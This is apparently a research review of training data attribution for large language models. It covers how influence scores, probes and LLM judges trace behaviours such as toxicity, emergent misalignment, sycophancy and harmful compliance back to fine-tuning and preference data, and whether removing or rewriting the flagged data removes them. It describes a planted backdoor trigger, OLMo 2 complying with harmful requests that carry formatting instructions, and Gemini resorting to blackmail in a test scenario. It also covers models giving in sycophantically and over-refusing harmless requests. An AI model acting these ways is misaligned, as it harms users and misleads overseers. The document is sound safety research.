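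These results are weaker evidence for attribution than they seem, because IF-Guide trains the model against the selected tokens. None of the comparisons in the table applies the same penalty to tokens chosen by a toxicity classifier, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the influence scores. The model also seems to have learned to suppress toxicity that it had still learned from the data. When the researchers subtracted a "toxicity" direction from the activations of the 1-billion-parameter IF-Guide model, it produced toxic text for essentially every prompt.

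Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on one H100 GPU. Using Pythia-160M and some numerical shortcuts reduces this to 7.5 hours, and the small model's selections worked about as well for training the larger models.

### Replacing the harmful answer with a trait direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, calculate each example's influence on how far the model's activations point in a trait's direction, rather than on the log-likelihood of an answer:

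I_v(z) = −∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is a training example, a(x) is the activation at one layer when the model processes a test text x, and v is a direction for the trait, such as a persona vector or an SAE feature. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights. A positive score means giving z more weight in training would move the activation towards the trait. The test text is still an answer from the fine-tuned model, but its exact wording affects the score less because v mainly represents the trait.

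Kowal and colleagues also use this formula to explain why simpler methods sometimes work. Let J(x) be the matrix that records how a(x) changes with each weight, and J(z) the same matrix for the training example. By the chain rule, the gradient of v · a(x) is J(x)ᵀv, and the gradient of the training loss is J(z)ᵀ∇ₐℓ(z), where ∇ₐ means the gradient with respect to the activation. If we ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, the score becomes

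I_v(z) ≈ −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐℓ(z)

If we also replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity, only −v · ∇ₐℓ(z) remains. Moving the activation in the direction of −∇ₐℓ(z) makes the dataset's response more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate this vector by the activation for the dataset's response minus the activation for the model's own response, which turns the score into the projection difference. Leaving out the model's own response gives a simpler score, the vector filter, which measures only how far the dataset's response points in the trait's direction.

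They therefore describe both methods as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, though rough ones. The matrix J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how the weight changes from training on one text affect the activations for another. Replacing it with the identity assumes the effect carries over perfectly, whatever the two texts are about. We expect the approximations to be worst when the training data look nothing like the behaviour they produce.

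Kowal and colleagues found roughly this when they tested the methods on emergent misalignment. They used one dataset each of extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. Half the responses in each dataset were flawed and the rest were sound. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset with LoRA and had an LLM judge score the model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. They then used the methods to rank the training examples, and retrained without the highest-ranked ones.

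Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The two projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice, where many responses sound malicious. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths problems. In one problem, Natalia sells half as many clips in May as in April, and the flawed response doubles the number instead of halving it. The mistake doesn't look evil, so there is little for a trait direction to detect.

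The researchers also trained models on only the highest-ranked 10 to 20% of the examples, and some of these models became more evil than models trained on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. Any method that picks mainly flawed examples would probably produce some of this increase, since half of the full dataset is harmless. Training on a random selection of flawed examples would show how much the ranking adds.

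The simpler methods are much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, which also needs a separate curvature calculation.

On real post-training data, the vector filter did best, though it takes the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which roughly 2 to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is useful to a developer, but the evil scores were low throughout. The lower evil score may also come partly from training on less data, since a small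 dataset changes a model less than a large one.

### Attributing a small model of the behaviour

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to show which parts of a behaviour each fine-tuning example changes. They fit a linear formula that uses 75 SAE features to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to start its answer with "I can't". They then simulate one training step on each example and calculate how the formula's coefficients would change.

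This can reveal side effects. One example, which taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between violent requests and refusal, as expected. But it also strengthened the link between requests about ethnic groups and refusal, and weakened the link between questions about copyright and refusal. The formula is a crude summary of the model. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 67% of harmful prompts, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome.

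The experiment covered only 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. The model responded appropriately to 85.0% of test prompts before fine-tuning, but to only 79.5% after fine-tuning on all 200 examples, because the training made it refuse too many harmless requests. The score rose to 84.0% when people reviewed the examples the method had flagged and removed those they agreed were misdirected. Automatic removal gave 80.0%. Habibi and colleagues used one random seed and did not test removing examples at random, so the gain may have come from the changed balance between refusals and helpful answers.

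### An unsafe behaviour that nobody planted

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a behaviour that appeared in ordinary post-training. Ai2 released versions of its OLMo 2 7B model from before and after DPO. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added a 50-word limit. Adding instructions about length, tone or format to other harmful requests had a similar effect, which was stronger in the 32B version.

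To find the preference pairs responsible, the researchers first needed clear examples of the behaviour. They had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, to which they added formatting instructions. They sampled 100 answers to each request from OLMo before and after DPO, with and without the instructions, and scored the answers with an LLM judge. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful answers only after DPO and only with the instructions.

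For each of these requests x, they ran two answers through the model as it was before DPO and averaged the activations over each answer. One answer, y_after, came from the model after DPO and the other, y_before, from the model before it. The behaviour vector is

b = average over the 150 requests of [h(x, y_after) − h(x, y_before)]

where h is the average activation. Each preference pair i gets a vector made in the same way from its chosen and rejected responses:

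dᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between b and dᵢ. A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way that the model's answers after DPO differ from its answers before. Both subtractions also remove much of what ordinary tokens contribute.

The researchers checked the behaviour vector by adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations. This made the model comply with harmful requests that included formatting instructions, but hardly affected its answers to plain harmful requests. So the vector seems to represent the specific behaviour rather than a general willingness to cause harm.

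The highest-scoring pairs were mostly requests for offensive writing with detailed instructions, where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse pattern. In one, the chosen response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The way Ai2 built the dataset may explain some of the harmful pairs. Several models answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and the answer with the best grade became the chosen response. A grader that rewards following detailed instructions could easily grade compliance above refusal.

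### Retraining OLMo 2 without the flagged pairs

The researchers then repeated DPO on edited versions of the dataset and tested each model on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real chatbot conversations. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs (8%) reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by either of two other methods reduced it by less. One method was a version of LESS adapted to DPO, which used the same 150 requests as its target. The other was an LLM judge that scored how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one.

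The methods' ranking depended on how much data the researchers removed. When they removed the least, both LESS and the LLM judge did better than the probe. The probe's advantage at 30,000 pairs may therefore come from finding many moderately relevant pairs rather than the few most harmful ones.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried keeping the 30,000 pairs and swapping their chosen and rejected responses, which reduced harmful answers by 78%. They take this as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. But swapping also trains the model on thousands of new examples of refusing such requests, so it could work even if the original pairs had not caused the behaviour. As with IF-Guide's penalty, removing the examples is the better test of what they did. Swapping slightly lowered the model's maths score, and both swapping and removal made it refuse slightly more harmless requests.

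The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing data by source. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset. For each model, the researchers calculated what share of its chosen responses were in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair in which either response came from one of the four models with the highest shares. This probably removed much more data than the other edits. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include a response from at least one of any given four. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four, so the result is weak evidence that these models' responses caused the behaviour. To test this, the researchers could remove the pairs involving four randomly chosen models and retrain.

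Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the LLM judge. The $30 doesn't include building the probe, which involved sampling and judging about 3.2 million answers. At the LLM judge's price of $500 for about 756,000 responses, judging those answers alone would have cost around $2,100. A less thorough search for good examples would be cheaper, and an auditor could reuse the probe on other datasets for the same model.

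### What made these searches easier

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for. Xiao and Aranguri had noticed OLMo's behaviour while reading real chatbot conversations and could then write thousands of requests to provoke it. Kowal and colleagues had a direction for evil, and Pan and colleagues had confirmed examples of harmful compliance.

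Xiao and Aranguri also tried to do without this knowledge. They took a random sample of ordinary prompts and computed a behaviour vector for each one, again by subtracting the activations for the answer before DPO from those for the answer after it. They compared these vectors with the vectors of randomly sampled preference pairs, then grouped prompts that were similar to the same pairs and pairs that were similar to the same prompts. Some groups reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and accepted afterwards. The preference pairs in one of these two groups rewarded compliance, but those in the other rewarded refusal, so the model had learned the opposite of what they were meant to teach.

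This would have alerted an auditor to a general loss of caution. But the groups mixed plain harmful requests with ones that included formatting instructions, and the researchers don't claim they would have discovered the role of the instructions this way. Someone also has to read each group and decide whether it is worrying.

Kowal and colleagues had more success with a much simpler case. They took a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and trained it to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They used a relative of the SAE to find features that this training had introduced, then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. Examples with the trigger ranked near the top (the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.946, where 1 would be perfect), even though the method had no information about the trigger. However, the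 hostile examples were very different from ordinary children's stories, and unintended traits in a large assistant are rarely so distinctive.

The structure of the data also helped. Planted examples form a small, distinct group, and if there are only 97 of them, removing the 100 top-ranked examples can eliminate almost the entire cause. Preference pairs help because the rejected response provides a ready-made contrast.

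An ordinary SFT example has to be contrasted with the starting model's own answer, and the difference then includes every way the dataset's style differs from the model's. The examples that teach a habit may also be spread across the whole dataset, with no clear boundary between them and the rest. That may be part of why Rosser and Lee, whose methods worked on planted data, could not beat random removal for most behaviours learned from a broad SFT dataset.

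## Does removing the flagged examples remove the behaviour?

The obvious way to act on a list of suspect examples is to delete them and train again. This worked fairly well for OLMo 2's preference pairs, and SFT data also looked promising. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) applied SFT alone to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, without later stages such as reinforcement learning. The resulting models scored much like the released ones on a range of safety tests, so for Gemini, at least, most of these properties are in place by the end of SFT.

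But when Rosser and Lee deleted the flagged examples from ordinary SFT data in July 2026, this mostly worked no better than deleting examples at random.

### Seven habits of an assistant

Rosser and Lee started from the pre-SFT version of OLMo 3 7B, which Ai2 had pretrained and then "mid-trained" on a further 100 billion tokens with a lot of maths, code, instructions and written-out reasoning. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on their sample of about 25,000 SFT examples, which produced a rough copy of Ai2's own assistant. The trained model separated its reasoning cleanly from its final answer 97.6% of the time, up from 35.2% before training.

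The researchers picked seven behaviours on which the trained model differed from the starting one: using bold text and other formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese government, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. They scored every training example for each behaviour with four kinds of method:

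- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence.
- A probe looked for activations typical of the behaviour. The researchers trained it on responses that a larger OLMo model had written to score +5 or −5 on the rubric.
- An activation method measured how training had changed the model's activations on each example, and compared this with the change on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
- An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated how much it might encourage the behaviour, even indirectly.

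They removed the top 10% of examples for each method and behaviour, retrained from the same starting point, and then did the same with the top 25%. Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal clearly reduced more than random removal did. Removing the examples flagged by the probe also seemed to eliminate references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, and the model scored like the starting model on all the other behaviours too. Anyone who had measured only ethical frameworks would have concluded that the probe worked.

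The result for "your feelings are valid" is the hardest to believe. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain a phrase like this, and 1.2% contain the word "feeling", yet removing about 2,500 examples didn't make the model say it any less. The judge's instructions were to ignore the topic of each example and look for patterns such as deference and hedging, so much of the 10% it flagged may have been unrelated to this phrase. A keyword search would have been a useful extra test, because it would have guaranteed that all 50 were removed.

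Rosser and Lee also tested the habit of presenting both sides by removing more and more of the data in the judge's order. The habit declined, but just as fast as when they removed examples at random.

They then tried changing the data instead of removing it. Bold text is easy to find because it sits between pairs of asterisks, so they stripped these from the training examples. The share of answers with bold text didn't fall. This result is less certain than the others. In a reader's quick replication, the share did fall when the asterisks were stripped from more than just the coding examples. The starting models also differed: 69% of answers already contained bold text in the replication, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader may have used different questions, so neither result deserves much weight until someone repeats the experiment.

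Finally, the researchers trained the starting model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the both-sides answers. The effects on bold text and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase.

Refusal falls when the flagged examples are removed, and it doesn't appear without them. Rosser and Lee took the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top quarter for refusal and added them to the coding data, and the model started refusing again. Passing both the removal test and the addition test is much better evidence that these examples cause refusal than passing either one.

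### The same methods on planted data

To check whether the methods were bad at finding the responsible examples, Rosser and Lee ran them on their half-and-half mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, where they knew which examples caused the misalignment. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| How the examples were chosen | Risky advice removed | Harmless removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
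|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 0 | 18.72 |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15 |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65 |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00 |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00 |

So the judge and the probe can find harmful data, and deleting it can remove the behaviour, at least when the data makes up half of the dataset and looks quite different from the rest. Finding 50 scattered examples among 25,000 is much harder. A closer control would plant a known habit in about 1% of a broad SFT dataset.

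EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than the activation method did, yet the resulting model was twice as misaligned. Chance may explain this, but harmful examples also differ in how much they contribute to misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, this time after SFT, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and no good advice. They trained 12 models for each way of filtering the data. Models trained on the full dataset gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

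The ranking clearly contains information, but a five-point drop wouldn't satisfy a developer who wants a safe model. The drop was small because a few examples are enough to cause full misalignment. Paulo and colleagues got it from a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples. Removing the most influential fifth left 4,720 examples of bad advice, 16 times that number. Under any ranking, a developer would have to remove nearly all the data to reduce misalignment much.

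They also tried a mixture that was half good advice. The moderation classifier WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC, but filtering with EK-FAC worked at least as well. So the share of harmful examples a method catches only imperfectly predicts what will happen after retraining.

### Taught or brought out?

Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons why removing the flagged examples didn't remove the behaviour. SFT might teach a habit through nearly all the examples, each contributing a little. Or the model might already have the habit before SFT, as part of an assistant character it picked up in mid-training, and SFT might only bring that character out.

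If the habit is spread thinly across many examples, removing the top-ranked ones would reduce it only slightly more than removing random ones, even if the ranking were perfect. Suppose the examples' pushes towards both-sides answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 0.2. The strongest tenth then push by about 1.35 units on average, so removing them takes away 13.5% of the total push, compared with 10% for a random tenth. That difference would be hard to see in the answers to 100 test questions.

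If SFT only brings out a character the model already has, the content of the examples matters even less. Any data that makes the model act as an assistant would also bring out that character's other habits, much as an actor told to play a butler doesn't need to be told to be polite.

Both explanations fit the coding experiment. The solutions to coding problems might carry faint traces of a liberal lean, or they might just bring out assistant behaviour already in the starting model. To separate the two, Rosser and Lee looked for the habits in the starting model. It often lost track of the question before showing them, so they began its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its own reasoning, and let it continue. They also compared only the answers that a judge considered usable replies from an assistant. The table shows these results next to the earlier ones.

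| Behaviour | Did targeted removal beat random removal? | Did coding data alone bring it out? | Was there still a gap between the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Validating feelings | No | Less strongly | Yes |
| Bold text | No | Less strongly | Yes |
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, siding with China | No | Yes | Smaller, and in some cases none |

In another test, Rosser and Lee took answers from Ai2's fully trained model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the starting model finish them. The starting model behaved much like the trained one for most behaviours, but not for refusal and validation of feelings. They conclude that SFT taught these two and mostly brought out the rest, though they say confirming this would take more work.

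The distinction can't explain why the model validates feelings. SFT seems to have taught this behaviour, but removing the flagged examples didn't reduce it. Either the methods missed the relevant examples, or many examples that never mention feelings teach a general warmth that leads the model to validate them.

OLMo 3 may also have already been trained on close relatives of the deleted examples, because its mid-training data included Tulu 3, an older collection from which Ai2 drew some of the SFT data. To avoid this problem, Rosser and Lee started from the model as it was before mid-training and trained it for four times as long. Targeted removal then worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings at the 10% level, and narrow data brought out less of the usual behaviour. This is what we would expect if mid-training had supplied part of the assistant character, but the improvement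 was modest, so mid-training isn't the full explanation.

These results are harder to interpret because the trained model was still a poor assistant. Only 49% of its answers counted as usable replies from an assistant, compared with 14.5% for the starting model and 98% for Ai2's own version. A model that is still learning to act as an assistant will show fewer of an assistant's habits if it gets less training, whichever examples are removed. In the experiments without mid-training, models that scored lower on the behaviours often scored lower as assistants too. This may be why the judge's curve and the random curve fell together. Repeating the experiment with full SFT would show whether the findings hold for a finished assistant.

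### Sycophancy with no sycophantic examples

The clearest case of a behaviour spread thinly across the training data comes from DPO, a later stage of the same model's training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 7B multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object, for example with "I think you are wrong." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

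Nothing in Ai2's preference pairs demonstrates this. Only 4% of them contain more than one exchange, and a text search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, neither response wrongly accepts the correction. An LLM judge also found that the chosen responses were no more agreeable overall than the rejected ones.

The behaviour seems to come from the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates predicted the trained model's rate with an R² of 0.76. The model gave in 12% of the time before DPO, 35% after training with the original pairing, and 0.6% after training on the same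 text with the chosen and rejected labels swapped.

Filtering had little effect on sycophancy, even when the researchers used the probe method that had worked on OLMo 2 to remove up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs. They also used logit-linear selection to pick the 25,000 pairs that should have taught the most sycophancy. Training on these pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points more than training on a random 25,000 did. A random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset at random and still get an equally sycophantic model.

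A probe removed one bad habit from an OLMo model but failed on another, so the outcome depends on the habit as well as the method. The first habit, OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests, came partly from a recognisable group of requests for offensive writing. For the second habit, the useful fact was which models had written the responses across the whole dataset. An auditor could have found this by testing the two Qwen models for sycophancy, without scoring any pairs.

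### Why replacing a response can work when deleting it doesn't

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into the same problem with SFT in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), which studied several odd behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash. These included expressing doubt that the year was 2026 when asked to summarise recent documents, and resorting to blackmail in an artificial test scenario.

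The researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data and trained pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them, changing only which models had written the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model both doubted the date and blackmailed. With OLMo's original responses, which came from other companies' models, it mostly did neither. The responses must therefore have caused the difference.

To find which responses mattered, the researchers then picked out the 734 of the 10,000 prompts for which one of the two responses mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's responses to those prompts and OLMo's responses to the rest was enough to make the model doubt the date. Using OLMo's responses to the 734 and Gemini's to the rest removed the doubts. But the doubts remained when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and trained only on Gemini's responses to the rest. Blackmail followed the same pattern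 with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

A retraining test based on deletion would have suggested that neither group of prompts was responsible for the behaviour. Google DeepMind's explanation is that when the clearest examples are removed, the student still learns the behaviour from related behaviour in the remaining ones. Gemini's other responses still come from a model that doubts the date, and without any date examples, the student sees nothing to contradict that impression. OLMo's responses give it examples that do. It is unclear whether the student infers a whole character from the remaining data or just generalises from milder examples that nobody flagged.

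The team concludes that scores estimating the effect of removing a few examples are useful only for behaviours that depend on a few examples. For other behaviours, every such score is accurate but close to zero, because removing a few examples has little effect.

### Rewriting the influential examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) examines whether removals like Rosser and Lee's failed because the methods picked the wrong examples or because deletion was the wrong intervention. It studies abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the SFT examples by their influence on abstention, with 300 unanswerable questions as the target. They then tried deleting, double-weighting and rewriting the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) at each end of the ranking.

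According to the influence scores, deleting the lowest-scoring examples or doubling the weight of the highest-scoring ones should make a model abstain more. Neither change reliably increased abstention in four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The effects were small, changed during training and sometimes made the model abstain less. Selecting twice as many examples or increasing their weight further didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

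Rewriting had much larger effects. The researchers kept each prompt and replaced its response with a short statement that the model couldn't give a reliable answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | Top 1,600 rewritten | Bottom 1,600 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
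| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the responses in the opposite direction, so that they agreed to help, made the models abstain less. In both directions, rewriting the selected examples had more effect than rewriting random ones, and rewriting more of them generally strengthened the effect. The models' abstentions also became less precise. When OLMo2-7B abstained, the question was unanswerable 77% of the time with the original data, but 68% of the time after the bottom examples were rewritten.

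A little arithmetic shows why the two interventions can differ so much. Let p(y) be how far training on a prompt with the response y pushes the model towards abstention. For small changes,

effect of deleting the example ≈ −p(y)

effect of rewriting y as y′ ≈ p(y′) − p(y)

One of the low-ranked examples asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original response makes up similarities. Suppose this response pushes the model away from abstention by 0.1, while an honest "I can't say" would push it towards abstention by 2. Deleting the example would then shift the model towards abstention by 0.1, and rewriting it would shift the model by 2.1. To check this idea, the researchers recalculated the influence scores with the rewritten responses. The scores rose, and those of the low-ranked examples changed from negative to positive.

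When deletion fails, the ranking may still have found prompts that are closely connected to the behaviour. It probably has if rewriting the responses to those prompts reduces the behaviour much more than rewriting responses to random ones. This doesn't show that the original responses caused the behaviour, because new responses can suppress a behaviour that came from elsewhere. The failed deletion is still the relevant result for an auditor who wants to know what a dataset teaches, but a developer who only wants to change the model can use the rewriting.

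The choice of examples mattered less consistently for refusals of harmful requests. With the original data, OLMo2-7B handled 79.2% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark safely. Rewriting the top examples as refusals raised this to 88.0%, while rewriting random ones left it at 79.5%. But when the researchers rewrote responses to comply instead, changing random examples lowered the score to 34.6%, almost as far as changing the top ones did (33.4%). A small amount of blanket compliance seems to damage this kind of safety regardless of which examples contain it. Rewriting the top examples as refusals also halved the model's score on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 51.6% to 25.2%. The researchers attributed this drop to excessive refusal.

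Deleting the 1,600 examples with the most influence on refusal, 2.5% of the data, barely changed OLMo2-7B's safety, even though refusal was the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could remove. The two results are compatible because Rosser and Lee deleted 10 or 25% of their data, and because the Tulu 3 data used to train OLMo2-7B contains a lot of deliberate safety training. Whether deleting examples removes a behaviour therefore depends partly on how many other examples teach it and how many the developer is willing to lose.

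## How far can influence scores be trusted on large models?

Deleting the examples with the highest influence scores often changed a model less than expected, possibly because the scores were wrong. The formula behind them relies on assumptions about training that don't hold for language models, and the shortcuts needed for large models add more errors. Researchers have checked influence scores by retraining models of up to about 8 billion parameters, with very mixed results.

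### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually break all three assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that a network with more weights than it needs has many minima, and that training usually stops before reaching any of them. At that point the Hessian may have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so the original formula is undefined.

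Stopping training early can even give a score the wrong sign. In the model with one weight and the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose the weight starts at 0 and training takes a single gradient step on the average loss with a learning rate of 0.5. This moves the weight to 2, well short of the mean of 4. The point 3 is above the weight and seems to pull it up, so the influence function predicts that removing this point would lower the weight to 1.75. But retraining for one step without it gives a weight of 2.17, because the remaining points have a higher mean.

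Researchers get around the missing inverse by replacing the Hessian with the damped matrix G + λI. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that this changes what the formula estimates. Write θˢ for the weights at which training stopped. The damped formula gives the exact initial effect of slightly changing ε, starting from 0, in a new problem, which is to find the weights θ that minimise

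average over training examples i of D(ŷᵢ(θ), ŷᵢ(θˢ)) + ε ℓⱼ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here ŷᵢ are the model's outputs on example i, and the Bregman divergence D measures how far they are from the finished model's outputs. For a language model's usual loss, D is the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities. When ε is negative, a higher loss on example j lowers the objective. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function.

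An influence score therefore describes what would happen if we made the finished model slightly worse at one example while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were. This is closer to making a model forget an example than to training it without the example. The calculation leaves out any effect the example had by changing later training. For this reason, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, interpret their scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight rather than as direct predictions of retraining.

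The scores also depend on λ, which the auditor has to choose. When λ is very large, the curvature hardly matters and the ranking is the same as for plain gradient similarity. When it is small, directions in which the training data barely constrain the model can dominate the scores.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable theoretical result in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming that the loss is convex. Non-convexity alone therefore does not make influence functions meaningless. The result does not establish how closely a short fine-tuning run approaches that limit.

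### Noise from retraining

Researchers usually judge influence scores by retraining the model, but the results of retraining vary with the random seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose predicting how the data affect the distribution of results across training runs.

Some examples can change that distribution a lot without changing its average. Suppose that without a certain group of examples, every run produces a model that gives misaligned answers 10% of the time. With them, the rate is 0% in half the runs and 20% in the other half. The average effect is zero, but a developer who trains only one model would want to know about the risk of getting the 20% model.

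The noise also means that small effects take many runs to confirm. If the standard deviation between runs is s, detecting a difference of d between two averages with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly 16(s/d)² runs of each kind. Rosser and Lee found that removing examples with EK-FAC lowered misalignment by 1.8 points more than random removal did. If s were 2 points, confirming this difference would take about 20 runs of each kind. Confirming an effect of 0.1 points, which would still be large for one example among thousands, would take about 6,400 runs of each kind.

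### When many examples teach the same thing

When many examples teach the same thing, an accurate influence score for each one is close to zero, and more training runs don't solve this problem.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on fictional facts and varying the number of documents that teach each one. One such fact is that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could not have learned these facts elsewhere, so the researchers knew which documents had taught them. They measured recall, which for a fact taught by N documents is the share of those documents ranked in the top N.

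With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. The other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the test questions but described other functions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. On a second task, which taught rules for sorting objects into queues, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

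BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout. The test was easy for it because each function had a unique name and each sorting rule had its own set of words, whereas a habit such as flattery has no such identifying words.

Part of the problem lies in the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

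The gradient of the ordinary training loss, −log p, equals 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the log-odds gradient doesn't vanish as the model becomes confident. When p is 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. So once the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state the fact contribute almost nothing to a document's score, and less predictable words dominate the score. In one document about the sorting rules, the highest-scoring tokens with ordinary gradients were the names of the objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the highest-scoring tokens were the outcomes, and the document rose to 12th.

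Using log-odds gradients and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The changes also helped in a retraining test on an existing benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and then retraining lowered the model's accuracy by 8% when TRAK used ordinary gradients and by 40% when it used log-odds gradients. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

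When data is redundant, identifying the responsible examples is a different goal from accurately estimating each one's separate effect. The ordinary gradient is small when the model has little left to learn from an example. The log-odds gradient still gives that example credit, which is more useful to an auditor who plans to remove the whole group of redundant examples. But all the tests used single-token answers, so it is unclear how much the changes would help with a habit that shows in long answers.

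### An early negative result

Researchers had reasons to doubt influence functions well before these tests. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, evaluated them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The paper, published in 2025, proposes three causes:

- **Approximation.** A large model's inverse Hessian is too big to compute exactly, so the estimates contain unavoidable errors.
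- **Convergence.** It is uncertain whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum, as the formula assumes.
- **Definition.** A change in the weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour.

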